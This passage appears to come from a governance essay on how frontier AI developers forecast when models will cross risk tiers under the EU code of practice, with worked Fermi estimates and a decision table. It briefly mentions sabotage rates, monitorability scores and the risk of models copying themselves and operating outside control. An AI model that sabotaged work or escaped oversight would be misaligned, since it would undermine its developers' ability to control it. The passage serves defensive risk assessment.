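Providers who sign the code generally divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers must state its assumptions and uncertainties. After release, they must make their best efforts to collect information that bears on the estimate.

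This duty mainly concerns capabilities. The code requires providers to define tiers by what a model can do and allows them to add what it tends to do. A provider therefore has to give a dated forecast for a sabotage rate or a monitorability score only if it builds that measure into a tier. Under a looser duty that also covers propensities, the provider must describe at a high level, in the report that accompanies a new model, how its more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, along with its development plans for the next six months.

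A Fermi estimate can produce the required dates, but they will be rough. Suppose the next tier starts at ten times the current model's time horizon, give or take a factor of three. At the fast growth rate given earlier, 17× a year, the horizon could pass the low end of that range, 3.3 times today's level, in about five months. At the slow rate, 3.6× a year, it would pass the high end, 30 times today's level, in about 32 months. For a quantity that grows slowly, the dates become almost meaningless. Opaque serial depth grows by perhaps 1.22× a year, so an error of a factor of three shifts the date by five and a half years.

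The European Commission's code also requires a safety margin when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in capability after the assessment, and for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider can work out that accuracy only if it has kept and scored its old forecasts. Suppose the measured rate was more than three times the forecast in only one of 20 cases. A provider whose limit is 9% could then start preparing when the forecast reaches 3%. The code also requires providers to act before proceeding if a risk is unacceptable or is likely to become so soon.

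Developers' policies use similar ideas. METR's (2025) sample framework for the code includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three capability areas, and again gives less attention to propensities.

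Such decisions are being made earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Because the run isn't finished, this documentation has to rest partly on a prediction of what the model will become.

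Martino Lena objects that providers still partly set their own criteria and don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. Preregistration would reveal some of these choices, because forecasters have to state the test, threshold and stopping rule when they register a forecast.

### What a factor of three can decide

An estimate that is good to a factor of three is enough when the developer would do the same thing at both ends of the range. These invented cases show the difference:

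| Decision | Estimate and range | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| How many people should review flagged cases? | 300 cases a day (100 to 900) | Yes: hire for 300 and arrange cover for 900 |
| How large a test will show about ten failures? | 1 failure in 1,000 runs (1 in 3,000 to 1 in 333) | Yes: 30,000 runs are enough even at the low end |
| When should work start on a safeguard that takes a year? | Needed in 5 to 32 months | Yes: start now |
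| Does the model meet a 5% limit for release? | 4% (1.3% to 12%) | No: measure it |
| Which of two training recipes is safer? | 3% and 4%, each within 3× | No: test both |

The estimate can justify precautions even when its range crosses a limit. If 1.3% to 12% is a 90% range with equal chances of missing on each side, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 12%. Preparing for that possibility is worthwhile if the harm from being unprepared would be more than 20 times the burden of preparing.

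OpenAI applied a similar standard when it tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports only that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. A low forecast, by contrast, isn't enough to justify a release, because some forecasts in the previous section missed by much more than a factor of three, and a developer can measure the finished model before releasing it.

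Between full evaluations, decisions can rest more heavily on a forecast. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating out of control. It later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, or about 2.2× either way. That was on trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. Its judgement also depended on the absence of risk-critical changes to the architecture, the training incentives, or what the model could do in its surroundings. If a developer reports such a change, the old forecast no longer applies, however accurate it has been.
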